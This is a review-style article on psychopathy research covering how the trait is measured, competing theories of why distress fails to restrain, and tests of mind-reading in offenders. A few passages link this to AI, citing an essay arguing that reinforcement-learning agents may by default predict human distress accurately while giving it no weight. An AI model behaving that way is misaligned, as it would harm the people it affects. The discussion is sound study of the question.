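# Psychopathy research and artificial agents that predict human distress without giving it weight

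## What psychopathy is, and the difference between predicting distress and being moved by it

Psychopathy is a combination of callousness, a readiness to manipulate, shallow emotion, and impulsive and antisocial conduct. People have these personality traits to different degrees, and psychologists have studied them mostly in offenders. People at the high end are often described as understanding others well without being much restrained by others' distress. Suppose two colleagues at a dinner think of the same joke about a third, whose wife has just left him. Both expect the table to laugh, and both can picture equally well how the man will take it. One tells the joke and the other says nothing, though both would have given the same answer if asked beforehand how he would feel.

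Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist, shaped the modern concept of psychopathy with his writing in the 1940s. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* (Campos, Rocha and Barbosa, 2023) recounts his "emotion paradox", that highly psychopathic people take in emotional information effectively but cannot use it to guide what they do. Researchers now dispute whether they do take it in effectively. *Empathic dysfunction in psychopathic individuals* (Blair, 2007) held that people with psychopathy have no trouble working out what others think and want, but *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) cites two later meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) that challenge this claim. The paradox also interests people who work on artificial intelligence, because a trained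 program might learn to predict human reactions accurately without those predictions restraining what it does.

### Defining and measuring psychopathy

Researchers usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which Robert Hare published in 1991. A trained rater interviews the person, reviews their institutional file and scores 20 items. Each item gets 0 for no evidence of a trait, 1 for some evidence or 2 for pervasive evidence, so totals range from 0 to 40 (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026, *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*). Most researchers count 30 or more as psychopathy. Many of them compare this group with people who score 20 or below and leave out everyone in between.

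Eight of the items form Factor 1, the interpersonal and affective traits, such as pathological lying, manipulation, callousness and shallow emotion. Ten form Factor 2, the lifestyle and antisocial traits, such as impulsivity, irresponsibility, poor control of behaviour and criminality. The other two items belong to neither factor.

Different combinations of traits can produce a total of 30 on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) describes that score as 15 of the 20 items applying to the person. But a man with the maximum on Factor 2 (20 points) and on the two items outside both factors (4 points) needs only 6 of the 16 points on Factor 1, which covers interpersonal and affective traits. Real cases seem to be less extreme. Among 178 imprisoned men who scored 30 or above, Radecki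 and colleagues recorded no Factor 1 score under 8. Still, a man can reach 30 with only half the available points on the traits most relevant to whether another person's distress moves him.

Researchers have long disagreed about how much crime belongs in the concept of psychopathy. Cleckley thought that some psychopaths never break the law, and he emphasized their lack of remorse and nervousness and their inability to love, all behind a normal and even charming front. Hare developed his checklist, the PCL-R, in prisons, and it gives crime more weight. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) point out in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* that the checklist's items include juvenile delinquency, parole revocation and criminal versatility. Critics of the checklist think crime may or may not follow from the personality. Frick (2022) reviews the competing models in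 *Some critical considerations in applying the construct of psychopathy to research* and finds that none settles which traits are necessary and sufficient. Researchers who select a group by total PCL-R score select it partly for its criminal history, and that history could explain a difference between the group and other people.

Psychopathy is also narrower than antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis in the American psychiatric manual that is based mostly on conduct. Blair cites rates of that diagnosis above 80 per cent in adult forensic institutions, far too high for it to identify anything specific about emotion.

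An interview and a file review take hours, so much research uses questionnaires instead. These measure psychopathic traits as a matter of degree, mostly in people who are not offenders. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023) describe the main ones in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*. The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale follows the PCL-R fairly closely. The Levenson scale separates "primary" psychopathy, roughly Factor 1, from "secondary" psychopathy, roughly Factor 2. The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure covers boldness (calm under pressure, social confidence), meanness (exploiting others without regard for them) and disinhibition (poor control of impulses). Much of boldness would be an asset in a job, and some researchers doubt that it belongs to psychopathy at all.

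Because psychopathy is defined in so many ways, estimates of how common it is vary a lot. In a meta-analysis of 15 studies and 11,497 adults from the general population, Sanz-García and colleagues estimated a rate of 4.5 per cent, with individual samples ranging from 0 to 21 per cent. The rate was 1.2 per cent where researchers had used the PCL-R or its short version, and 5.4 per cent with other instruments. It was 7.9 per cent for men and 2.9 per cent for women. It was also higher among employees of certain organisations than in community samples, at 12.9 per cent against 1.9 per cent, but the figure for employees rests on only three studies with 668 people in total. In the North American prison samples that serve as norms for the PCL-R, 15.7 per cent of men and 10.3 per cent of women scored 30 or more. Sanz-García and colleagues later tried to translate several rival definitions into one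 personality questionnaire, which they gave to 682 Spanish adults, and found a rate of about 0.55 per cent. If the traits vary by degree, as most of the evidence suggests, none of these is the true rate in any strong sense, because the rate depends on where someone draws the line.

In children researchers speak of callous-unemotional traits. Frick gives the four signs that the American manual, the DSM-5, lists under the heading "limited prosocial emotions": lack of remorse or guilt, callous lack of empathy, little effort in important activities, and shallow emotion. Clinicians can add that heading to a diagnosis of conduct disorder, which covers serious and persistent rule-breaking and aggression. The World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-11, has a similar entry with a fifth sign, reduced sensitivity to punishment. Researchers often use a 24-item inventory that a parent can fill in.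 *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, a twin study *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*

One of the items is "Does not care who gets hurt to get what s/he wants". Frick warns that calling such traits "a dimension of psychopathy" can harm the child who gets the label.

### Knowing a feeling and sharing it

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, intend or feel. Blair explains it with the Sally-Anne task, the classic test for young children. A child watches a doll called Sally put her marble in a basket and leave the room. While Sally is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for it. To answer "in the basket", the child has to keep track of Sally's belief while knowing that it is false. Most healthy children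 can do this from about the age of four.

Suppose the experimenter also asks how Sally will feel when she finds the basket empty. Answering "upset" takes affective theory of mind, which is knowledge of what someone else feels. A child can give that answer without feeling upset. If the child's own mood sinks along with Sally's, that is affective empathy, which is feeling something in response to another's feeling. The two terms are easy to confuse, and Song and colleagues warn readers against doing so. Many papers also use "cognitive empathy" to mean roughly the same thing as theory of mind, so the meaning of a reported "empathy deficit" depends on the test used.

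Researchers disagree about what the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test measures. Participants see only the eye region of a face and pick the word that fits the person's state of mind. Some count this as affective theory of mind and others as plain recognition of expressions, which may be a separate skill.

Radecki and colleagues also distinguish empathic concern, which is caring about how the other person fares. Concern and shared feeling can occur separately. A nurse who no longer winces at needles may still take great care to spare a patient pain, and someone who finds another's misery unbearable may simply leave the room. Affective empathy is therefore one possible reason, and perhaps an important one, why a person holds back from hurting others, but it isn't strictly necessary.

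### Four steps from foreseeing harm to holding back

For the joke to stay untold on the man's account, the speaker has to do four things:

1. Predict how the man will react.
2. Use the prediction spontaneously, without anyone's prompting.
3. Give the predicted hurt weight, so that it counts against telling the joke.
4. Act on the result.

A speaker can fail to hold back a hurtful joke for several reasons. One speaker wrongly expects the man it is about to laugh along. Another would predict that he'll be badly hurt if anyone asked, but doesn't think of it while everyone is laughing. A third thinks of it and doesn't care. A fourth cares and decides to keep quiet, but blurts out the joke after a third glass of wine.

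The psychologist James Rest proposed a similar scheme for moral behaviour in general, with four components: sensitivity, judgment, motivation and character. *Putting the Pieces Back Together*, an article on his model, also says that a failure to act morally can arise at different points. The four steps leave out Rest's judgment about which action is most justifiable, because a person can spare someone's feelings without any view about what is justified. They also divide his "sensitivity" into having a prediction and using it.

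The difference between considering another person's feelings spontaneously and doing so when prompted matters for experiments, because asking participants a question already prompts them. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review, describes a brain-imaging study that tested the two separately. Participants watched clips of a hand being hurt, once with no instruction and once with the instruction to imagine what the person in the clip was going through. Most tests of theory of mind resemble the instructed version.

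A little arithmetic makes "weight" more exact. Let $G$ be what the speaker gains from the joke, $D$ the hurt he predicts, and $w$ the weight he gives it:

$$\text{value of telling the joke} = G - w \times D$$

Suppose the laugh is worth 2 to the speaker, the man's hurt is $D = 5$, and silence is worth 0. If the speaker gives the hurt a weight of $w = 1$, the joke scores −3 and he keeps quiet. With $w = 0.1$ it scores 1.5 and he tells it. The joke and silence score the same at $w = 0.4$. A speaker will score the joke at 2 if he misjudges the man and puts $D$ at 0, if he never thinks of the man and so leaves out the hurt, or if he does not care and has $w = 0$. All three speakers deliver the same insult, so only an intervention would tell them apart. Correcting the speaker who misjudged the man should silence him, and asking the distracted one "how will he take it?" might do the same. Neither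 would help with the speaker who does not care, because he already knows the man will be hurt and has taken that into account.

It is also hard to tell why a speaker stays silent. If the man is the speaker's boss, hurting him will harm the speaker's own interests, which lowers $G$, so even a speaker with $w = 0$ may stay silent. Weight is the part of the speaker's restraint that would remain if the man could never help or harm him. Weight can also be negative, in which case the speaker takes some pleasure in the hurt. This is cruelty rather than indifference, although the meanness scale of the Triarchic measure includes some of both.

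### Reward, expected value and prediction error

The learning experiments on psychopathy and the debate about artificial agents both use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a mathematical account of how an agent (an animal, a person or a program) learns from outcomes which actions to take. Each action leads to an outcome that counts as good or bad by some amount. When engineers train a program this way, they supply a reward function, a rule that turns each outcome into a score. People have no supplied reward function, so researchers have to infer from their behaviour how good or bad an outcome was for them.

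The agent keeps an expected value for each action, its running estimate of how well the action turns out. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, give the standard rule for revising it:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(r_t - V_t)$$

Here $V_t$ is the expected value at trial $t$ and $r_t$ is the outcome the agent received. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error that the agent adds to its expectation. At a rate of 0.9, the latest outcome makes up nine tenths of the new estimate, and outcomes from three or four trials back have almost no effect. Those older outcomes still have a noticeable effect at a rate of 0.2. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses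 between two pictures, one of which pays off more often, and researchers look for the learning rate that best reproduces the participant's choices.

The same rule covers punishment. Learning to withhold an action because it has brought punishment is called passive avoidance. Suppose past rewards have given an action an expected value of 5, but from now on it loses 10 points every time, while doing nothing scores 0. An agent with a learning rate of 0.2 revises its estimate from 5 to 2 and then to −0.4, so after two punishments it has reason to stop. With a learning rate of 0.05, it needs eight. If the rate stays at 0.2 but the punishment registers as −1 instead of −10, it needs nine. Someone who only counts mistakes could hardly tell whether an agent learns slowly or gives punishment little weight.

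The second agent lacks a strong aversive value signal, an internal signal that marks an outcome as bad and makes the actions leading to it less likely. The outcome can be something that happens to someone else. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge describe tasks in which participants learn which of their actions bring rewards to another person or keep that person from harm. In these tasks, $r_t$ is the outcome for the other person, and its effect on the learner depends on how much the learner cares about what happens to that person.

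Whether a program gives weight to the distress it predicts depends first on its reward function. A program rewarded only for laughter might well learn to predict when a joke will hurt a divorced man, since his visible hurt can stop the laughter, but it would use that prediction only to get more laughs. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an essay on artificial superintelligence, Steven Byrnes argues that reinforcement-learning agents are ruthless in this way by default. He exempts today's language models because he thinks their abilities come mainly from imitating people. Whether learned agents do end up predicting human distress accurately while giving it no weight, and how anyone could recognise one that did, are open questions. People with psychopathic traits are the obvious human precedent, but only to the extent that they predict distress well.

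## Theories of why distress and punishment fail to restrain

Psychopathic offenders reoffend especially often. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* traces the long interest in their fear responses to this fact, since the threat of punishment apparently does too little to motivate them. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, some involving fear for oneself, some the response to a victim's distress, and one attention. All of them explain why a restraint is missing, but a person without the restraint still needs a motive to do harm. Blair (2007), in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, gives the example of poverty, which is unrelated to the emotional traits of psychopathy but provides a reason to rob someone.

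### Low fear

The oldest of these theories goes back to an experiment published in 1957 by the American psychologist David Lykken. He sounded a buzzer before giving young offenders an electric shock and recorded their skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. Offenders who fitted Cleckley's description of psychopathy reacted less to the buzzer than others. They were also worse at avoiding responses that brought a shock in a separate learning task.

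In Lykken's theory, fear turns knowledge of a punishment into restraint. A cue that has come before punishment, such as a raised voice or the thought of the act itself, makes the person afraid. The fear is unpleasant, and dropping the action relieves it. Someone who feels little fear at the cue may know just as well what could follow but has little reason to stop.

In 1965 Robert Hare, who later devised the PCL-R, made the idea more precise. *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* (Eisenbarth, Patrick and colleagues, 2026) recounts his proposal that psychopaths' fear rises unusually steeply as a punishment approaches. Suppose two men each plan a burglary three days before being arrested for it, and both have a fear level of 10 when the police arrive. If the first man's fear halves with each day that separates him from the arrest, it is 1.25 during the planning. If the second man's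 fear falls to a tenth with each day, it is 0.01. The second man illustrates Hare's proposal, since he feels almost no fear while planning the burglary.

Hare tested this by counting down to a shock. Blair's *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual* reports that in such experiments, most offenders reacted more strongly as the shock drew near, while psychopathic offenders reacted less, and only when it was much closer.

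In 1980 the psychologist Don Fowles connected low fear to reinforcement sensitivity theory, Jeffrey Gray's account of the brain systems behind motivation. One system drives approach to rewards and another organises fight, flight or freezing. A third, the behavioural inhibition system, holds back actions that may bring punishment. In later versions of the theory, it responds to conflict between wanting something and wanting to avoid it. Fowles suggested that this inhibition system is weak in psychopathy, though Gray never accepted this. If Fowles was right, a psychopathic person should pursue rewards and run from danger normally, and have trouble only with holding back an action.

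Low-fear theories predict weak reactions to threats even when no one else would suffer. In these theories, another person's distress matters only indirectly, as a sign that punishment may follow. In the joke example, a fearless speaker might worry too little about losing his friends, but the theory makes no prediction about how much he cares about the man he hurts.

The evidence for low fear is now mixed. People usually blink harder at a sudden noise while looking at an unpleasant picture. Offenders with very high Factor 1 scores do not, a finding that Eisenbarth and colleagues describe as consistent. People with psychopathic traits also tolerate more pain. Results on social stress, such as having to give a speech, are less consistent. The brain's response to a person's own mistakes is smaller in people with higher PCL-R scores, but in a meta-analysis of 16 studies the difference was only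 about a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference was also associated with the impulsive and antisocial traits rather than the callous ones. Cleckley thought an inability to learn from mistakes was characteristic of psychopathy, but if it came from a failure to notice them, the difference should have been larger.

*A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory* (Dickison, Neo and colleagues, 2026) tested Fowles's idea on 231 adults in Dunedin, New Zealand. The researchers had advertised for people with convictions, anger problems or a talent for conning others, among other features. They scored each person on four sets of traits: affective (callousness and shallow emotion), interpersonal (manipulation and dominance), disinhibition and boldness. They then measured the sensitivity of Gray's systems with questionnaires and scalp electrodes.

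The questionnaire results roughly fit low-fear theories but support them only weakly. People with stronger affective traits or more boldness reported less anxiety, and bolder people also reported less fear. But boldness partly means fearlessness, so bolder people report less fear almost by definition, and the researchers regard the anxiety scale as a measure of worry rather than of Gray's inhibition system.

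For the brain measure of inhibition, participants clicked a mouse in response to arrows, and on a quarter of the trials a tone signaled that they should withhold the click. When the tone came after a medium delay, they stopped about half the time. The conflict between going and stopping should be strongest at that delay, so the researchers looked for extra rhythmic activity over the right front of the head on those trials. No planned correlation between a psychopathic trait and a brain measure remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers then split the sample into thirds, and the most disinhibited third had stronger conflict signals than the others, although a weak inhibition system should have produced weaker ones.

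That last analysis was unplanned, and scalp electrodes mostly pick up activity near the surface of the brain. The null result still counts against Fowles's theory, because an earlier study by the same group had found small links that this one did not reproduce. The result is less relevant to prisoners with high PCL-R scores, who were the subjects in most of the original evidence for low fear.

### Distress that interrupts an attack

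Fear of punishment is a poor explanation of why most children learn specifically not to hurt others. Blair points out that a smack seldom comes straight after the misdeed, and comes only if someone willing to use force is nearby. The parent who delivers the smack is the best predictor of the pain, so the child learns to fear that parent and may learn little about hitting others. The victim's distress, by contrast, is present nearly every time the child hurts someone.

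Blair's first theory of psychopathy, from the 1990s, starts from the victim's distress. Suppose a boy hits his sister to get a toy. Seeing her distress makes him draw back, much as some animals break off an attack when the opponent shows submission. This reaction doesn't require a rule against hitting or any idea of what she is thinking. After enough such episodes, he associates hitting with distress, and hitting itself makes him recoil. Eventually the mere thought of hitting her has the same effect, and he stops before she cries.

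Blair called the source of this recoil the violence inhibition mechanism. Metapsychology's *The Psychopath*, a review of a book on his work, describes the mechanism as innate and shared by many mammals. *Cognitive-Emotional and Inhibitory Deficits as a Window to Moral Decision-Making Difficulties* cites some direct evidence for the first step, from research in which a victim's sad face generally ended aggression among children aged four to seven. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder* divides the mechanism into perceiving the distress and stopping the movement. A child could therefore fail to stop either because a sad face has little effect on him or because it affects him without stopping his movement.

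A boy without the mechanism would keep hitting his sister while she cried. Later he could still tell an adult that hitting is wrong, because he had heard it many times, but hitting itself would not feel unpleasant to him.

This leads to a prediction that does not follow from low fear. Researchers ask children whether hitting or talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it. From the age of about three and a half, children tend to answer that hitting would still be wrong but talking would not. Teachers punish both, so fear of punishment cannot explain the difference. If the difference comes from victims' distress, people who hardly respond to distress should treat hitting more like talking in class. Blair reported in 1995, in his first study of the question, that psychopathic offenders did.

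The theory can also explain how someone could understand other people's mental states well and remain unmoved by their distress. *Responding to the emotions of others* (Blair, 2005) describes a sad face as an aversive signal that discourages the behavior that caused it and prompts the observer to make amends. Theory of mind depends on largely different brain regions from this response. This fits Blair's disputed view that psychopathic people have trouble only with a specific form of emotional empathy.

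### Failing to attach bad value to an action

The violence inhibition mechanism does not explain why psychopathic offenders reacted weakly to electric shocks in Hare's countdown experiments, since the shocks involved no one else's distress. Blair later proposed a broader theory, which *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* calls the integrated emotion systems theory. It treats other people's distress as one of several kinds of punishment.

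This theory centers on the amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in the brain's temporal lobe that links things and actions to good or bad outcomes. Other regions represent what the person sees or is about to do. When cells for "hitting" are active at the same time as amygdala cells responding to a victim's fear, the connection between them strengthens. After enough repetitions, the idea of hitting alone activates the amygdala.

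Blair lists three ways this could go wrong. The bad event may send too weak a signal into the amygdala. The amygdala's cells may respond too weakly to a normal signal. Or the connections may fail to strengthen, however active the cells are. In the learning rule from reinforcement learning, a weak signal corresponds to a punishment that registers as −1 instead of −10, and connections that fail to strengthen correspond to a low learning rate. Blair did not expect anyone to separate these possibilities soon, because they all lead to much the same behaviour.

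The amygdala passes the expected value of an action to the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, adjoining regions at the front of the brain above the eyes. When a person could do several things, cells there that represent the different actions compete, and the expected values help determine which action is chosen. The weighted hurt, $w \times D$, would enter the speaker's decision about the joke at this stage. Other cells in the region compare the actual outcome with the outcome the amygdala signalled. A mismatch weakens the old link, so the person can give up an action that used to bring reward and now brings punishment.

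In Blair's theory, value can be missing because the amygdala never attached it, or it can be present but have too little effect on the choice. He considers the amygdala the more basic problem. Animals and people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex can still learn that a cue predicts something unpleasant, so such damage alone could not explain Lykken's result.

Since the fault is in attaching value to things in general, the same people should respond weakly to shocks, frightened faces and even emotional words. Most people recognise "murder" as a word faster than a neutral word. Blair attributes this to signals the amygdala sends back to the regions representing the word, and cites experiments in which psychopathic participants showed no such advantage. The theory also extends to rewards and happy faces, which low-fear theories do not cover.

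Blair does not regard psychopathy as simple damage to the amygdala. Some abilities that seem to depend on it, such as judging a state of mind from the eyes, appeared intact in the studies he reviewed in 2007. He also concedes that his model explains how people come to find an act bad and avoid it, but not why they consider it immoral. In *Dysfunctional neurocognition in individuals with clinically significant psychopathic traits*, Blair (2019) states the core of the theory, which is that people with these traits find the "punishment" of someone else's distress less aversive and so learn less from it.

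*Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* (2016) reports results that fit poorly with both Lykken's and Blair's theories. Judging by their skin responses, "primary" psychopaths, who have little anxiety, learned to fear a cue normally, while the anxious, "secondary" psychopaths reacted weakly. Both groups showed larger amygdala responses than the comparison participants, whereas Blair's theory predicts smaller ones. Other imaging studies have found weaker responses, so this result is not conclusive. But it suggests that low fear is not essential to psychopathy, and that earlier samples may have mixed people who differ in this respect.

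### Attention fixed on a goal

The American psychologist Joseph Newman denied that the basic problem is emotional. *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy* (Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes his theory that psychopathic people have difficulty adjusting their behaviour once a "dominant response set" is in place, meaning once they are already intent on doing something.

Most people pursuing a goal still notice signs that something is wrong. A man telling a joke sees a listener stiffen, shifts his attention briefly to the reaction and changes the ending. According to Newman, a psychopathic speaker does not make that shift, so he barely notices the listener's face and finishes the joke as planned. If he had been watching the face from the start, he would have responded to it like anyone else.

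The deficit should therefore disappear when the person is attending to the threat. Newman's group tested this in 125 prisoners by measuring how much the expectation of a shock strengthened their startle response to a noise. Psychopathic prisoners showed a deficit only when the task directed their attention to something other than the threat cue. In *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders*, Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman (2011) also varied the timing of the threat cue, in 87 other prisoners. The deficit appeared in only one of four conditions, in which participants were already focused on something else when the threat cue appeared. Lykken's theory does not explain why the order should matter.

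Newman's theory also predicts that psychopathic people have trouble with side information unrelated to emotion. Smith and Lilienfeld's meta-analysis found support for this, but the average correlation between psychopathy and such difficulties was about 0.20, which means psychopathy was associated with only about 4 per cent of the variation in performance. That seems small for the root cause of the condition, although defenders of the theory dispute parts of the analysis.

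*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (2018) found that psychopathic people could produce a range of emotional responses when researchers asked them to try. The study distinguishes being unable to respond from not responding, and notes plenty of evidence that psychopathic people do not respond this way in daily life. The finding is hard to reconcile with a complete incapacity for emotion. It fits Newman's theory fairly well, although the researchers do not commit to it.

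One of Blair's two replies is that the evidence on attention is mixed. In three studies in his 2019 review, psychopathic participants' brain responses came close to normal when they were told to attend to the emotion, strengthen it or empathise. In two others, their responses to pain differed most from normal when they imagined the pain happening to another person.

His other reply is more speculative. Suppose that psychopathic people respond to a picture in proportion to its intensity, that other people respond twice as strongly, and that nobody's response can exceed 10. A picture of intensity 3 produces responses of 3 and 6. If close attention raises its intensity to 10, both groups respond at 10, even though one is still only half as sensitive. A test with faint threats could decide between the explanations. If attention is the whole problem, the groups should respond equally whenever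 they attend to the threat, however faint it is. If Blair is right, they should differ when the threat is too faint to bring either group's response close to 10.

Newman's best evidence also bears only indirectly on restraint towards others, because the startle experiments threatened the participants themselves. A man who responds normally to a shock when he is watching for it might still care very little about someone else's pain, even when he watches it just as closely.

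### Unusual drives and no defect

Steven Byrnes, who wrote the essay on ruthless AI, objected to the word "deficit" in an online discussion of psychopathy. He argues that someone who doesn't enjoy scary films, when most people do, need not have anything broken in their brain. He suggests that everyone may have something like a dial for how pleasant or unpleasant each thing is, and that psychopathic people may have some of their dials at unusual settings.

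On this view, a person can learn perfectly well and still learn little from punishment. Rejection by playmates teaches a child to stop hitting only if the child minds being rejected. The same reasoning applies to laboratory games in which psychopathic participants keep making responses that lose them points. They may have been giving up points for fun, and Byrnes suspects that a lack of aversion would help them win some other games. He also suggests, without claiming confidence, that most people may get into the habit of considering how others feel because doing so feels good, and that some psychopathic people may never acquire the habit because it doesn't feel good to them.

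Byrnes predicts that a psychopathic child who grew up with rewards and no punishments would still become a psychopathic adult. He doubts that people want to spare their children suffering because someone once punished them for causing it. Blair would presumably agree on the second point, since he also thinks that most people find others' distress unpleasant from the start. Byrnes adds that some psychopathic people may be mean to relieve chronic boredom. This would give them a motive to cause harm, whereas the other theories explain only why they lack restraint. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* (2025) lends some support to the general idea. People with stronger psychopathic traits were more willing to approach frightening things, and their appraisals suggested that they enjoyed the fear.

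Much of this is compatible with low fear, or with Blair's suggestion that bad events produce too weak a signal. The main disagreement is over outcomes that a psychopathic person does dislike. If his ability to learn is intact, he should learn as fast as other people from a loss that bothers him as much as it bothers them. To test that, researchers need a measure of how unpleasant he finds the loss, other than his failure to avoid it. Without one, the view could fit nearly any result, because its supporters could always say he didn't mind the loss enough.

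### The theories and the four steps

More than one of these theories may be right. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* (2026) suggests that emotional dysfunction in psychopathy may arise from different processes rather than a single deficit. Many combinations of traits add up to 30 on the PCL-R, so one prison sample could easily include a man who ignores a victim's face because his attention is on something else and another who sees it and does not care. The table shows how each theory relates to the four steps from foreseeing harm to holding back.

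| Theory | Predict the reaction | Use the prediction unprompted | Give it weight | Act on the result | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fear | Intact | Intact | Punishment arouses too little fear; others' distress matters only if it may bring punishment | In Fowles's version, the system that stops an action is weak | Normal fear of a coming shock in psychopathic people, wherever their attention is |
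| Violence inhibition mechanism | Not needed | Not needed | Harmful acts never become unpleasant in themselves | A victim's distress does not interrupt the attack | A normal recoil from victims' distress in psychopathic people |
| Integrated emotion systems | Mostly intact, but with trouble recognising sad and fearful faces | Emotional cues attract less attention | The amygdala attaches too little value to the harm | The orbitofrontal cortex makes poor use of that value | Normal amygdala responses to punishment and distress, and normal learning from both |
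| Response modulation | Intact | Fails when attention is on another goal | Normal for whatever the person attends to | Fails because the warning never registered | A weak response to distress even when the distress is the focus of attention |
| Different drives | Intact | Rare, because it brings no satisfaction | Low, because others' distress is not very unpleasant | Intact | Slow learning from outcomes that the person dislikes as much as others do |

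## Tests of what people with psychopathic traits know about minds and morals

Most of the main theories of psychopathy assume that a psychopathic person can predict how someone else will feel, and none treats poor mind-reading as the root of the problem. Psychologists have been testing this assumption since the 1990s, mostly by showing prisoners stories or photographs and asking what someone in them thinks or feels. A few experiments have tested whether psychopathic people also keep track of other people's mental states when nobody asks them to. Others have tested their judgments of right and wrong.

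### Mind-reading on request

In 1996 Blair and colleagues gave short stories to 25 psychopathic offenders and 25 other offenders and asked them to explain the characters' behaviour. In a typical story of this kind, a girl unwraps a present from her grandmother, dislikes it, and says it is just what she wanted. A participant who answers that the girl wants to spare her grandmother's feelings has inferred a motive the story doesn't state. The psychopathic offenders explained the characters' behaviour about as well as the other offenders did.

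In 2003 Richell, Blair and others gave the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test to 19 psychopathic offenders and 18 other offenders. People taking the test look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose which of four adjectives best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. Again, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

Both studies compared psychopathic offenders only with other offenders, so they could not show whether offenders in general are somewhat bad at reading minds. Dolan and Fullam raised this objection in 2004 in *Theory of mind and mentalizing ability in antisocial personality disorders*, and added a comparison group of 20 men who worked in prisons and secure hospitals. They tested 89 violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder, 30 of whom counted as psychopathic on a shorter version of the PCL-R. Nearly everyone passed simple false-belief stories like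 the Sally-Anne task, and also harder ones in which one character is wrong about what another believes.

Their most informative task used ten stories about a faux pas, a remark that the speaker doesn't realize will offend someone. For example, a guest might call the curtains ugly without knowing that the host has just chosen them. To understand what went wrong, a reader has to track both what the guest doesn't know and how the host will feel.

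The psychopathic men noticed the faux pas as often as the staff did, with average scores of 8.7 and 8.4, and they knew who had committed it. They did worse on two questions about what the speaker and the listener were thinking. The staff averaged about 8.3 on both, while the psychopathic men averaged 6.4 on one and 4.9 on the other. The article's text and table differ on which of these scores is for the speaker. The psychopathic men also scored lower on a question about how the people in the story might have felt, at 7.8 against the staff's 9.0. Most of the offenders defended their answers with flat statements of fact, for example that the speaker was only saying what they thought, since the curtains were disgusting.

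Dolan and Fullam concluded that such men understand a faux pas and are indifferent to its effect, which would demonstrate Cleckley's paradox. The scores don't establish this, because a man who could not tell what the listener felt would also score low on those questions, a possibility Dolan and Fullam also mention. The antisocial men who were not psychopathic scored just as low, at 6.2 and 4.7 on the two questions about states of mind, so the cause is not specific to psychopathy. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by paying for each correct answer. The money might motivate someone who knows how the listener feels but doesn't care about him, but it wouldn't help someone who doesn't know.

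A larger study from Spain also suggests that the ability is intact. Flórez, Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, gave the Eyes test to 204 prisoners and rated them on the PCL-R and on a second clinical scale that depends less on criminal history. Total PCL-R scores had no clear relation to performance. Prisoners with a more impulsive and irresponsible lifestyle did slightly better, but so did younger prisoners, and once the researchers took age into account, none of the PCL-R scores predicted performance.

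*The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a review, describes a study of 110 British adults by Lockwood and colleagues. In the perspective-taking task, participants watched animated shapes and judged what the shapes seemed to think or intend. People with more autistic traits did worse, while psychopathic traits made no difference. The researchers also measured how far participants shared other people's feelings, and found that psychopathic traits, but not autistic traits, were associated with less sharing. The null result for psychopathic traits on the perspective-taking task is more convincing because the same task detected a difficulty associated with autistic traits, though a sample of 110 could have missed a smaller effect.

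Psychopathic people seem to have more trouble when a test is complicated. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* cites a study in which adolescents watched a 15-minute film of a dinner party. Those with strong callous-unemotional traits were worse than the others at judging what the characters felt. The characters are white and middle-class, though, so participants from other backgrounds may do badly for reasons unrelated to psychopathy. In another study, psychopathic adults could tell that a cartoon character loved some object, but had difficulty judging that he loved the same object as a second character.

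### A small deficit that most studies could not detect

Song and colleagues pooled 142 results from 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with stronger psychopathic traits do slightly worse on average on tests of theory of mind (pooled correlation −0.126, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.168 to −0.083). They included only tests with right and wrong answers and left out tests of recognising basic emotions in faces. An earlier meta-analysis had found that psychopathic people are somewhat worse at those too.

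A correlation of −0.126 means that differences in psychopathic traits account for about 1.6 per cent of the variation in test scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, then in a randomly chosen pair of people, the one with stronger psychopathic traits will do worse on the test about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 times in 100 if traits and test scores were unrelated.

For schizophrenia, meta-analyses report correlations between 0.48 and 0.53. If two groups of equal size are compared, psychopathy's correlation of 0.126 corresponds to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4 points on an IQ test. The schizophrenia correlations correspond to 16 to 19 points. Even depression (0.28) and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.21) go with larger deficits than psychopathy does. So Blair was probably wrong that psychopathic people have no trouble working out what others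 think and want, but their trouble is too slight to explain much of what they do to other people.

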